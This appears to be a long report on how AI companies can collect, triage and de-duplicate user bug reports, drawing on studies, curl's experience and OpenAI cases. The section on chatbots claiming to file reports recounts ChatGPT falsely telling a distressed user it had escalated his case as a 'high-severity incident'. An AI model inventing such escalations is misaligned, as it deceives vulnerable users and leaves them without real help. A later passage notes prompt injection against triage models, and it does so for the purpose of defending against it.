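*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI use in bug reporting, covers the 120,918 bug reports opened in 101 open-source projects from the start of 2024 to the end of September 2026. In 3,000 of the reports, people had used AI or maintainers suspected it. About half of these were highly complete, compared with a third of the others, but maintainers were not significantly more likely to confirm the bugs. The odds that maintainers would confirm a bug were more than twice as high when people used AI to reproduce the failure, while using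 AI to write the report had no clear link with whether the bug was real. Even so, maintainers rejected 24% of the test cases that AI had produced, compared with 5% of the others.

CUEZILLA's models relied heavily on readability and lists. A language model can now add both to any report in seconds, so a well-organised report is weaker evidence of a careful reporter than it used to be.

Suppose an assistant expands "your AI deleted my emails" into "The agent misunderstood 'archive' as 'delete', causing the permanent loss of 312 newsletters." The misunderstanding is a guess, the loss isn't permanent because the messages are still in the bin, and the sentence leaves out the contract. A user in a hurry might approve it because it sounds right, and an engineer would then read the guess as the user's own account.

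Giving the assistant better evidence helps with part of this. BugScribe, the tool in *Automatically Enhancing the Quality of Android App Bug Reports* (2026), connects the user's text to what the app does when it runs, and wrote better reproduction steps than tools that relied mainly on the text. In an AI product, the assistant can use the trace to correct the claim about permanent loss. It should ask the user about anything the trace lacks, such as why the contract mattered, and leave the field blank if the user doesn't answer.

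The form should label machine-written text, keep the user's original words unchanged, and tell the user that a model is involved. FeedAIde's instructions to its model state that the user doesn't know they are talking to one, because the researchers thought that knowing might put people off. Leaving users unaware of this is a poor choice when they are complaining about an AI system.

### The preview

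A preview protects private material and also lets the user catch such errors and notice if the form has attached the wrong session. Nine of BURT's 18 users called its running list of reported steps useful, and six more called it somewhat useful. Some used it to check that nothing was missing. The gym employees wanted to know, before sending their feedback, whether it would be anonymous.

The argument against a preview is that it adds a screen just when people think they have finished, and many will click through it unread. None of these studies measured how previewing the attached data affects how many people send a report. A compromise is a single line above the send button, such as "Includes this chat and 312 senders and subject lines, but no message text. Sent with your name." Users can open the full list from there to check or remove something.

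### A chatbot that claims to have filed a report

Many people will complain to the chatbot itself, since it is already open and answers immediately. The case of Allan Brooks shows what can go wrong. For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened once Brooks realised the belief was false.

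Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. When Brooks doubted this, it insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status, and it said the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

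ChatGPT had invented all of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or check whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, reporting severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He objected that this was a serious report and asked for the safety or legal team. The next message discussed hallucinations in general and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, but without success.

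False confirmation can be worse than having no channel, because people who believe their report went through have no reason to try anything else. Brooks was unusually persistent. Adler mentions another user in distress, who died that April and had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

When a user asks a chatbot to report something, it should therefore either file a real report through a tool connected to the company's tracker and give the user a receipt, or say that it can't file one and link to the form. Claude Code's drafted reports show that the first option is practical, and they let the user decide whether to send them.

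The tracker should issue the receipt, and the product should display it outside the model's text, because a model that can invent an escalation can also invent a case number. For the same reason, the chatbot should answer questions about progress only by looking up the case. Adler recommends giving a chatbot a current list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. The tests should include a distressed user who repeatedly asks whether anyone has really received the report, because ChatGPT's claims became more elaborate as Brooks pressed it.

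### Different people, different forms

Bettenburg's team recommended separate interfaces for novices and experts. New reporters benefit from guidance and from questions spread over several pages, while experienced ones prefer to enter everything on a single page. The BURT results suggest that help can benefit both groups, though in different ways. Among people who had never reported a bug, 34% of the steps were wrong with the form and 7% with BURT. Among the most experienced, 13% of the steps were missing with the form and 3% with BURT. These groups were small, with 12 to 15 reports for each tool.

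The form can be short by default, with a link for adding technical details such as request identifiers, a test case, the number of runs or a file. There is then no need to ask people whether they are novices or experts. Some reports, such as Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, need more space than a box under a chat answer.

People should be able to report in their own language. One reporter in Bettenburg's survey had seen open-source projects immediately close reports that were not in English, even though the software was available in other languages. Machine translation now makes such rejections hard to excuse. The company should keep the original next to the translation, particularly when the complaint is about wording, because a translation may soften the offensive phrase. FeedAIde takes its language from the phone's settings, which is convenient but gives some people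 the wrong language, so users should be able to change it.

The form should ask fewer questions of people in distress. A person in Brooks's position should not have to choose a category, rephrase an answer or reread the conversation to find the worst message. One open text box and a clear way to reach a trained member of staff would be enough to begin with. People who have just been harmed are often rude, so staff also need to focus on what a report describes, whatever its tone. One developer in Bettenburg's survey warned that rude or sarcastic reports are less likely to get attention.

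Some people cannot shake a phone to open a form, see a small grey thumb icon, or use a mouse to highlight part of an image. Every step, including opening the form, should therefore work with a keyboard and a screen reader, and the form should not expire while someone is typing slowly. Speech is also worth offering because it would suit people who find writing difficult. AppEcho, a research tool from 2014, let people send a short audio recording from inside the app.

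## Sorting reports by urgency and validity

A form that requires only two answers will bring in many reports with little detail, and staff cannot read them all with equal care. Triage determines which ones they open first. The people doing triage have a few minutes per report, which is seldom enough to find the cause. They only need to decide who should look at the report next and how soon.

### Six questions in order

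The right-hand column answers each question for the completed email report, which arrived on the morning of Thursday, October 8.

| Question | What the answer leads to | The email report |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone in danger now? | If yes or possibly, trained staff take over at once | No |
| Can staff tell what happened? | If not, they ask a question and keep the report open | Yes, from the trace |
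| Is it a failure, or does the reporter disagree with intended behaviour? | Disagreements go to the people who write the policy | A failure: the user asked for archiving and got deletion |
| How severe is it? | A level on a short scale | High |
| How widespread is it? | An estimate, or "unknown" | Unknown |
| How soon must someone act? | A date or time | Restore this user's mail today; find other users' lost mail before October 31 |

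Staff should ask whether anyone is in danger before asking whether the report is clear, because people in a crisis may write badly or leave out everything the form asks for. They should judge the danger from the reporter's words, without waiting for a trace.

One report can't show how many people a failure affects, so "unknown" is an acceptable answer. An engineer can often estimate the number by searching the service's records, in this case for sessions in which the agent called the delete tool and then told the user it had archived something.

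The deadline comes last because it depends on the other answers. The user needs the contract by Friday morning. If the fault began with the system prompt of October 1, the bin will start erasing other people's mail on October 31, which gives the engineers about three weeks. Some reports also start a legal deadline, which belongs in the same field.

### Failures and disagreements

Even for ordinary software, it is hard to tell whether a report describes a failure. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read 7,401 reports from five open-source Java projects and compared each report's label with what developers had done about it. The label was wrong in 42.6% of cases. Of the reports labelled as bugs, 33.8% had led to something else, such as an improvement (9%), a change to the documentation (5%) or a new feature (4%), but under 3% of the reports labelled as feature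 requests turned out to be bugs.

Developers had still acted on the third of bug reports that the team didn't count as bugs, since the team examined only reports closed as fixed. Its definition of a bug was also narrow, roughly a defect that needed a correction to the code. One report complained that a program could use too much memory when it fetched data from an Oracle database. The team counted this as an improvement because the solution was a new algorithm, though the distinction would hardly matter to someone whose server had run short of memory. Another report said that the program ignored a setting, and developers resolved it by correcting a spelling in the documentation.

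Reports are also mislabelled when the list of types is too short. Two of the projects used a tracker that offered fewer types by default, and 57% and 60% of their "feature requests" were something else, compared with at most 9% in the other three. An AI company's list probably needs at least model behaviour, product fault, unclear documentation, missing feature, disagreement with policy and "don't know yet". Staff should correct the label when they close the case, because Herzig and colleagues could classify the reports only by reading the later discussion and sometimes the code change. Even with written rules, a second reader disagreed with the first on 340 of the 3,093 reports they both classified.

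A model's closest equivalent to a specification is a published behaviour policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to act. An answer that breaks the policy is a failure. If a user reports a chatbot for refusing to forge a doctor's note, and the policy requires that refusal, the user is disagreeing with intended behaviour. Staff should not mark such a report "invalid", because the policy may be wrong and the people who write it need to see the complaints.

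A policy also has gaps. OpenAI has used AI judges to search conversations for behaviour that affected users badly. Most of the examples it published would also violate the Model Spec, but OpenAI suggests that starting from the effect on users could help find areas where the Spec is less prescriptive. Users' reports can also reveal such gaps, provided that the list includes a category for problems the policy doesn't cover.

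A general policy won't define "archive", so for the email agent, staff would check the email company's help page and the user's request. If the system prompt's line about storage limits was an instruction to delete old mail, the model did what the deployer instructed. The user still lost a contract, so this is a failure regardless of who has to correct it.

### Severity and urgency

A short scale is easier to apply consistently than a long one. These four levels are based on the worst outcome that is reasonably likely if nobody acts.

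| Level | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Death or serious injury, or a permanent loss for many people | A chatbot helps a suicidal user make a plan |
| High | Serious or lasting harm to one person or organisation | A chatbot keeps describing a journalist as a criminal; an email agent bins a signed contract |
| Medium | A loss that someone can put right with some effort | A coding agent breaks a program and costs its user an afternoon |
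| Low | Annoyance | Thai characters appear in an English answer |

The email report is rated High because the contract and 311 other messages will be permanently deleted on November 4 unless someone restores them. One could argue for Medium because restoring them is easy, but someone has to read the report in time to do it.

The words "reasonably likely" limit how many reports reach the top level. curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, also has four levels, and its maintainers settle doubtful cases by looking at how they judged recent ones. In autumn 2026 they received a report of a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. They rated it high rather than critical because an attack required many unlikely conditions.

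Urgency may have little to do with the size of the harm. If an agent has queued 400 wrong but harmless meeting invitations to go out at nine o'clock, the problem is minor but has to be fixed before nine. A report about a month of delusions that ended last spring describes severe harm, but the reporter may no longer be in danger. Severity can still affect the deadline. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl moved its next release forward by a few weeks because of one high-severity flaw, and included fixes for 21 less severe ones.

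A single combined score would lose information as soon as staff helped someone. Once staff restore the email user's messages, that person's case is no longer urgent, but the severity stays High because the agent could do the same to the next user.

### Vague reports of grave harm

Suppose someone's entire report is "your bot nearly killed my brother". Staff should reply before closing it as unintelligible, even when they have a long queue. A reply takes perhaps two minutes to write, so even if only one such report in a hundred is real, staff would spend a little over three hours to find it. The reply should give an emergency contact and ask whether the brother is safe now, which product he used, and roughly when. If nobody answers, a senior colleague should decide whether to close the report. A few reruns without a failure don't justify closing it, because a rare failure can take many reruns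 to reproduce.

Allan Brooks's report to OpenAI described specifically how ChatGPT had encouraged him to build weapons and urged him to contact the National Security Agency, but it got only generic replies. Adler concedes that many support staff are not equipped to handle users in crisis and that OpenAI receives an enormous volume of questions. But support staff who can't handle a crisis can still recognise one and pass it on, if their job requires them to do that first.

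### The arithmetic of an automatic filter

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive each week and 100 of them are urgent. At six minutes each, reading everything would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working full time. A classifier, a program that scores each report and flags those above a threshold, can reduce this. Say it catches 90% of the urgent reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Urgent reports flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
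- Other reports flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- All flags: 585, of which 90, or about 15%, are urgent
- Urgent reports missed: 10

Reviewing the flags takes 58.5 hours. In general, if *b* is the share of reports that are urgent, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are urgent = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

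Ordinary reports outnumber urgent ones by 99 to 1 here, so even a 5% error rate produces more than five false alarms for every urgent report correctly flagged. Staff should know this in advance, or they may conclude after a few days that the flags are worthless.

A threshold that misses fewer urgent reports takes more hours of review. The next table shows this trade-off, assuming that the scores of urgent and other reports follow two bell curves of equal width, positioned to match the 90% and 5% above.

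| Threshold | Wrongly flagged | Urgent caught | Urgent missed | All flags | Share urgent | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 73 | 27 | 172 | 42% | 17 hours |
| As above | 5% | 90 | 10 | 585 | 15% | 58.5 hours |
| Loose | 10% | 95 | 5 | 1,085 | 9% | 108.5 hours |
| Very loose | 20% | 98 | 2 | 2,078 | 5% | 208 hours |

Moving from the strict threshold to the original one takes about two and a half hours of review for each additional urgent report. The next five take ten hours each, and the last three about 33 hours each. That much time may be worthwhile for a report about a risk of suicide but excessive for one about a mailbox that someone can restore next week, so a company could reasonably set different thresholds for different kinds of harm.

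The missed reports are hard to find by sampling. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten, staff would have to read about 2,400 of the 9,415 unflagged reports, which would take 240 hours. It takes less time to read the reports just below the threshold and to send in test cases with known answers. Outside testers did something similar for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in autumn 2026. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no parental alerts. Outside testers cannot tell whether a classifier missed the chats or a later step held back the alert, but the company could check its own records.

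### Language models as triage staff

A language model can also read the evidence and propose a cause. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment that tests its devices every night. A system built on GPT-5.4 fetched the logs of a failed test and wrote a report with a likely cause, the evidence for it and next steps. The researchers ran a single-agent version and a version with several cooperating agents 30 times each on two real failures. The single-agent version took about 40 seconds and cost about seven US cents per report. The multi-agent version took about three times as long and cost roughly twice as much, but was not consistently better.

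Six practitioners rated reports on both failures, and their ratings for correctness, usefulness and trust ranged from the lowest mark to the highest. They warned that a plausible wrong conclusion keeps influencing an investigation after people put the report aside. If the agent calls part of a log normal, one said, "then you might not even think about looking there." Some reports gave wrong times for log entries, which made the entries hard to find. The confidence value helped little because nobody had checked how often conclusions with a given confidence were right. Participants repeatedly named the evidence section as one of the most valuable parts, so it may be better to show engineers the relevant log lines before the proposed cause. Because the study covered only two failures and had no independent score for accuracy, it is better evidence of how such reports mislead people than of how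 often they do so.

curl's maintainers have counted how often a machine gets severity wrong. On November 5, 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for security flaws in open-source code, emailed them 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not even bugs, and one had the matter backwards, so that the suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner had thus found a real problem in 41 cases and overstated most of them, though curl had also recently raised its own bar for calling something a vulnerability.

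Both cases suggest letting a model gather evidence, propose a label and flag possible danger, but having a person close reports. An unnecessary flag wastes six minutes, but if a model wrongly closes a report, nobody may ever notice.

### Junk, campaigns and reports written by machines

curl's maintainers had a much worse time with AI before this. During 2025 people sent in more and more invented security flaws that a chatbot had written up convincingly. Stenberg reckoned that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for between 30 minutes and three hours, so a worthless page of text could cost up to 12 hours of work.

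The curl team tried several defences. LWN reported from one of Stenberg's talks that a form requiring people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them to GitHub. The move to GitHub was a mistake, according to *curl security moves again* (2026), and on March 1 the project returned to the reporting platform HackerOne, still without rewards.

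After that, the invented reports practically disappeared. According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg's April post, 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, and volume had doubled again. Ending the payments may have driven off the opportunists, but a poll found the same trend at dozens of other projects, so better models probably explain much of the change. Willison quotes Stenberg as counting more than one report a day by May, four to five times the 2024 rate. Every recent report has involved AI to some extent. The reports are far too long, often hundreds of lines, but many include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be the hard part of writing a report.

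Since October 26, curl has handled low and medium vulnerabilities in public on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. A new report gets the tag "ASSESS", which the maintainers later replace with "NONE", "LOW" or "MEDIUM". They can reopen the decision if someone makes a good argument. Only reports of high and critical vulnerabilities stay private. An AI company could copy the tags more easily than the public assessment, because its reports contain people's conversations.

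A rule against AI-written reports would therefore discard reports of real failures, and people would evade it anyway. Judging the evidence makes more sense. An AI company has an advantage over curl because it holds a record of the session and can check whether the model produced the reported words. Someone can still coax a model into an awful answer and report it as spontaneous, but the record would normally show the coaxing. Reports without a session are easier to invent, so staff can ask for more evidence before acting on one, unless it mentions danger.

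Organised complaint campaigns need similar treatment. If 5,000 people follow a link and complain about the same answer to a political question, staff should judge that answer once, on its merits. They should not rate it as more severe because many people complained, or dismiss the complaint because it was organised.

Instructions in a report, such as "mark this as resolved", can also manipulate the model that triages it. The user may include them unintentionally, because an agent's trace can contain the web page that misled the agent. The triage model should therefore not be able to close reports, send messages or open other users' files.

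Some reports have no human author. A project can accept these by enrolling in a scanner, as curl did with the OSS Scanner, so that it has asked for the reports and knows who runs the tool. Stenberg still spread the 45 findings over several days to avoid overloading the team. A company that lets AI agents file reports directly could require their operators to identify themselves, limit how many reports each operator may send in a day, and keep these reports in a separate queue from those people write.

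### When there are more reports than reviewers

Reading all 585 of a week's flags takes 58.5 hours, so if the reviewers have only 40 hours a week, they can read 400. If they work in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 185 flags a week, and after ten weeks a new flag waits more than a month. If they start with the highest scores, they reach about 86 of the 90 urgent reports in the week they arrive, assuming the bell curves described earlier. Someone still needs to be responsible for the remaining flags, because they include about four urgent reports a week.

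Overload also displaces other work. In his weekly email of June 5, 2026, Stenberg apologised that security reports had kept him from merging more of curl's pending changes. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports during July. They came back rested, and Stenberg knew of no harm from the pause, though he said it was too early to be sure. A company whose chatbot talks to people in distress could pause its queue for feature requests, but not its queue for reports of danger.

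Besides receiving user complaints, OpenAI uses software to flag chats, usually ones that nobody has complained about. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, chats in which a user seems to be planning to harm others go to a small team that can ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with millions of messages. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, and the number doesn't show how many chats were still waiting for review.

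In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators used the automatic stream to look for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' copy of a New York Times investigation. Executives were already receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT in March, two months before Brooks's experience, according to the MIT Media Lab's copy of the same investigation.

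User reports help only if someone has time to read them. In a shared queue, they would compete with a far larger number of chats flagged by filters. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of harmless chats would produce close to 50,000 false alarms from a million chats, which would take nearly 5,000 hours to review at six minutes each. User reports therefore need their own queue, with reviewers whose time the company does not divert to flagged chats.

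## Recognising duplicate reports

Many reports describe a problem that someone else has already reported. *GitBugs* (2025), a collection of bug reports, lists 6,255 duplicates among 28,824 Firefox reports, or 21.7%. Recognising duplicates saves staff from investigating the same fault several times, but they first have to decide what counts as a duplicate.

### Four meanings of "the same"

Two reports can have the same text, symptom, fault or correction, and they can match in one of these but differ in another. In the email service, for example, the line about storage limits in the system prompt might make the agent delete mail it should archive.

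| Two reports | Text | Symptom | Fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two users write "your AI deleted my emails". One lost mail to the storage line, the other to an archive tool that moves messages to the bin | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| One user lost newsletters and another lost old attachments, both because of the storage line | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| The agent deleted one user's mail because of the storage line and another's because of a memory note | Different | Same | Different | Same, if the company adds a confirmation step before deletions |
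| The storage line caused deletions on the web and in a phone app with its own copy of the prompt | Different | Same | Same | Different, since someone has to edit both copies |

A report is a duplicate if the failure it describes was caused by the same fault as one already reported. Staff cannot be sure of this until an engineer has found the fault. Before then, they can only group reports into provisional clusters, mostly by symptom. This is often enough for support staff. For example, if several users report missing mail, support staff can restore it in the same way whatever removed it.

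### A test based on prevention

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for whether two failures are of the same kind. The paper's method needs one because it puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session with an AI agent will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The researchers gave a language model records of coding sessions and this test: "would the same specific mechanism detect or prevent both incidents?" Two incidents are different if a mechanism that prevents one would miss the other. The mechanism has to be concrete, so "verify your work" does not count. For one version of the grouping, the instructions add that two engineers who read the description should build equivalent mechanisms.

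The test is useful because it gives engineers a measure to build for each group of reports. It works less well when nobody knows the fault, because people can then think only of measures aimed at the symptom. For example, checking the agent's claim against the final state of the mailbox would detect deletions caused by the storage line, a memory note or a broken archive tool. The test would group all three, but the engineers would still have three faults to find. The test can also separate reports that belong together. Anthropic believes that one caching bug made Claude Code forgetful and also used up users' limits too fast, but before anyone knew about the bug, nobody would have proposed a single measure against both problems.

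The number of groups also depends on how one applies the test. Li and colleagues grouped the model's descriptions from 738 sessions with a failure by similarity and got 538 kinds of failure. When they asked the model to sort similar descriptions itself, they got 451. A company can still use the test for provisional clusters if staff write down the measure they had in mind and review the clusters once they know the cause.

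### What duplicates add

Many projects close duplicate reports and ignore their contents. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much information this loses by comparing original reports in Eclipse and Mozilla before and after merging in their duplicates. In Eclipse, merging added an average of 0.918 stack traces per original report, an increase of about 180%, and 0.631 operating systems. The number of screenshots roughly doubled in both projects, while the number of patches (proposed code fixes) grew by less than 10%.

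Much of the added material was repetition. On average, only 0.281 of the 0.918 extra stack traces contained a code location near the top that the original report lacked. A repeated stack trace still has some value, because it suggests that two crashes followed the same path through the code. The study counted the added information but did not test whether it helped anyone fix a bug.

The session trace is an AI agent's nearest equivalent of a stack trace, which lists the running functions. Duplicate reports probably help more with session traces, because an engineer can compare the circumstances. If six people report deleted mail and all six traces contain the storage line but only one contains a memory note about newsletters, the note becomes an unlikely explanation before anyone has run a replay. Each trace also provides another starting point for replays, which matters when the failure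 occurs in only a small share of runs. As with reports from different operating systems, if the same failure occurs on the web and in the phone app, the fault is probably not in either app.

The paper gives several reasons why people file duplicates. Some reporters don't search for existing reports first, or are new to bug trackers. Others search and find nothing, which probably explains why 33 people reported the same Eclipse memory problem over almost 900 days. One fault can also produce failures that look unrelated. Some people report again on purpose because nothing has happened, like the reporter who wrote "I raised this issue several times, but it is still a problem." Others click the submit button twice, which accounted for 521 of Eclipse's duplicates.

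Duplicate reports call for different responses depending on why they were sent. Software can automatically combine reports duplicated by a double click. A person who reports again out of frustration is telling the company that the failure persists, and perhaps that nobody answered the first report.

Discarding duplicates also discourages the people who write the best reports. One reporter in the survey complained of spending a long time on a very detailed report, only for someone to mark it as a duplicate of a much worse one. A developer suggested using material from the later report to improve the earlier one. Developers in the survey did not consider duplicates a serious cause of delay, so there is little to gain from discarding them. Companies should merge duplicates and keep everything in them for as long as each reporter's consent allows.

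### Finding and judging matches

Nobody can compare each new report with thousands of old ones by hand. A practical system uses a fast search to find a few possible duplicates, then compares those with the new report more carefully.

The search usually relies on embeddings. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "All newsletters have vanished" should come out close to "your AI deleted my emails", though they share no words. Embeddings are less reliable for exact strings such as error codes, so a keyword search should run alongside them. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) describes a tool that combines the two searches to triage reports about firmware, the software that starts a computer. An old report gets 1/(60 + *rank*) points from each search, where *rank* is its position in the results, and the five reports with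 the most points become candidates. A report that comes second in both searches scores 0.0323, narrowly ahead of one that comes first in one and fourth in the other (0.0320).

Trace and version data can then help rule out reports that only sound alike. If one agent called the delete tool 312 times and another called only the archive tool, the two users probably encountered different faults, even if they wrote the same five words. A deletion on September 28 can't have been caused by a line added to the system prompt on October 1. Reports from different versions can still be duplicates, because both versions may contain the faulty part.

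A language model or a person then compares the new report with the remaining candidates. TianoForge instructs its model to count two reports as duplicates only if they share the same root cause in the same component, and to answer no when in doubt. The model should also cite its evidence, such as matching tool calls, so that a person can check the match quickly.

When two reports match, the system should link them without deleting either. The link should record who or what made it, the evidence for it, and whether it means "same symptom" or "same fault". Each report keeps its own trace, severity and deadline. If two people lose mail to the same storage line, the fault is the same, but staff have two mailboxes to restore, and the second person may have lost something far more important.

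### How accurate the matching is

A matching system's precision is the share of its matches that are real, and its recall is the share of real matches that it finds.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested a matcher on 17,177 pairs of bugs that AI tools had found in three programs. The matcher first used six similarity measures to remove 97.3% of the pairs, without losing any of the 67 real matches. A language model then judged, for each remaining pair, whether fixing the cause of either bug would also fix the other. Its only errors were on three pairs where the right answer was debatable.

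In *I let the AI close duplicate issues. Then I turned that off*, a maintainer reports that embeddings alone returned too many issues that merely shared a theme. The maintainer now labels an issue a duplicate only if its title also matches exactly, and sends the other candidates for review. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026), a search tool for journalists, used a similarity threshold alone to find repeated pages in a release of about 2.7 million, accepting lower precision in order to catch most repeats.

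| Source | What it compared | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paina and colleagues | Bugs found by AI tools | Similarity filter, then a language model | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| *I let the AI close duplicate issues* | 50 GitHub issues | Title match and embeddings | 92% | 85% |
| *Epstein Files Engine* | Pages of documents | Similarity threshold | 28% | 86% |

The material differs too much for a fair ranking, and none of it includes complaints from users of AI products. The bugs in PROBE came with a file, line numbers and the code itself, which made them much easier to match than a complaint such as "your AI deleted my emails". A report with a trace is closer to PROBE's bugs, so the same method might work nearly as well on it, but this would need testing.

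A company should test its system on a few hundred pairs of its own reports. *Deja Vu at Scale* (2026), which looked for duplicate steps in software tests, warns that the best similarity threshold changes with the vocabulary. The pairs should also be recent, because *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (2022) found that researchers had mostly tested older tools on old reports, and those results are a poor guide to how the tools do on new ones. Even careful answer keys contain mistakes. *GPTrace* (2025) used a benchmark that was supposed to contain 61 distinct causes of crashes, but only 54 remained after researchers removed the overlaps.

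Tests of duplicate detection should include many pairs of reports that look alike but describe different faults, because random pairs can miss a method's errors. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), one common method wrongly matched none of the random pairs of company names, but 4.6% of the pairs that shared a distinctive word.

### How wrong links spread

With *n* reports there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 reports make 499,500 pairs. If a system wrongly matches 0.1% of them, it creates about 500 wrong links. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of reports, so 10,000 reports make about 50 million pairs and, at the same error rate, about 50,000 wrong links.

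The wrong links do most damage through chaining. If report A matches B and B matches C, simple software puts all three in one cluster, although nobody has compared A with C. Suppose the 1,000 reports come from 100 faults, with ten reports each. There are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of reports between any two groups, so the chance of at least one wrong link between them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Each group would then have wrong links to about nine others on average, and the chance that chaining merges all 1,000 reports into one cluster is over 99%.

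In practice, errors are concentrated among reports that look alike, not spread randomly across pairs as this calculation assumes. The system is therefore more likely to merge five different faults that all involve missing mail than to group missing mail with rude poems. Staff would find such a cluster harder to recognise as wrong because its reports all seem to belong together. A good judging step helps a great deal. In each run, PROBE's language model wrongly matched at most one of the 17,110 non-matching pairs. At that rate, 1,000 reports would produce at most about 29 wrong links.

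Chaining can merge unrelated clusters even when every link is correct. The email user's report described two faults. The agent deleted mail it should have archived, and it mistook a contract for a newsletter. One person might report only that the agent deleted newsletters, and another only that it archived a lease. Both reports would match the email user's, but they describe different faults. The email user's report should therefore belong to both clusters without merging them.

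When Li and colleagues grouped failures by similarity, they used a stricter rule that required every pair in a group to pass the threshold, so one stray link could not join two groups. This leaves more small clusters for someone to combine later, but combining two small clusters is easier than untangling a big one. A simpler precaution is to let software add single reports to a cluster but require a person to approve any link that would join two established clusters.

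### Suggestions and automatic closing

In June 2026, GitHub began showing possible matches while someone is still writing an issue. According to GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues*, the form lists up to three existing issues, and the person can look at them or carry on. A wrong suggestion usually wastes a few seconds, but if the person accepts it, decides that the company already knows, and leaves, nobody learns what they would have reported. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that people become reluctant to add details once they see an existing report. The form should therefore let people attach their own session to a suggested match with one click. An AI company can't show users each other's reports, but it could show short descriptions of known failures written by staff.

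Other projects let a bot close suspected duplicates. The best-documented case is the public tracker for Claude Code, which was receiving about 2,000 new issues a week in early 2026. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026), an analysis that Claude wrote at azkore's request, describes the process. A language model looked for issues similar to each new one and listed them in a comment. Three days later, a bot closed the new issue unless its author had given the comment a thumbs-down. Another bot locked closed issues after seven days, so nobody could add to them. By March 14, the tracker had 10,069 closed issues labelled as duplicates, almost a third of all the issues ever filed there.

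If the bug was still there, the user's only option was to file a new issue, which the model could match to the locked one and the bot could close again. In one case, users whose session names had disappeared filed at least 12 issues about this and related problems, and worked out that the program looked for the name only near the end of a session's file. Four of these issues, including one of the earliest, were closed as duplicates. Information that would have helped an engineer was spread over a dozen pages, some of them locked.

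OrcaSlicer, a program that prepares models for 3D printing, has a bot with the same three-day limit, though any comment from the reporter also stops it. Both systems treat silence as agreement, but a reporter may be away for three days. Reporters can also only compare symptoms, and two reports are duplicates only if they come from the same fault. Letting a model look for matches is reasonable at 2,000 issues a week. Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, also runs a model on every new issue, but the workflow that runs it doesn't close any. Google's issue tracker, which Skia (a graphics library) uses, closes duplicates but lists them under a "canonical issue", so they are still easy to find.

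The maintainer with the 50 test issues tried letting a bot close issues as duplicates only when its confidence in the match was above 0.95. The bot was wrong about once a quarter, which led to a public argument, and the maintainer turned it off.

Next.js, a framework for building websites, has had better results. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes an agent that spent an average of 30 minutes on each old issue, searching for related issues and for evidence against its first conclusion. Maintainers read the evidence before closing anything. Of the 1,462 issues closed, 278 were duplicates. The original reporter or anyone who had commented could reopen an issue within 14 days by replying with a reason, and only three were reopened. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the closures were correct, because people who reported a bug years ago may no longer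 be watching. The project now automatically closes up to 25 issues a week, if a second agent has looked for reasons to keep each one open and agrees that it should close.

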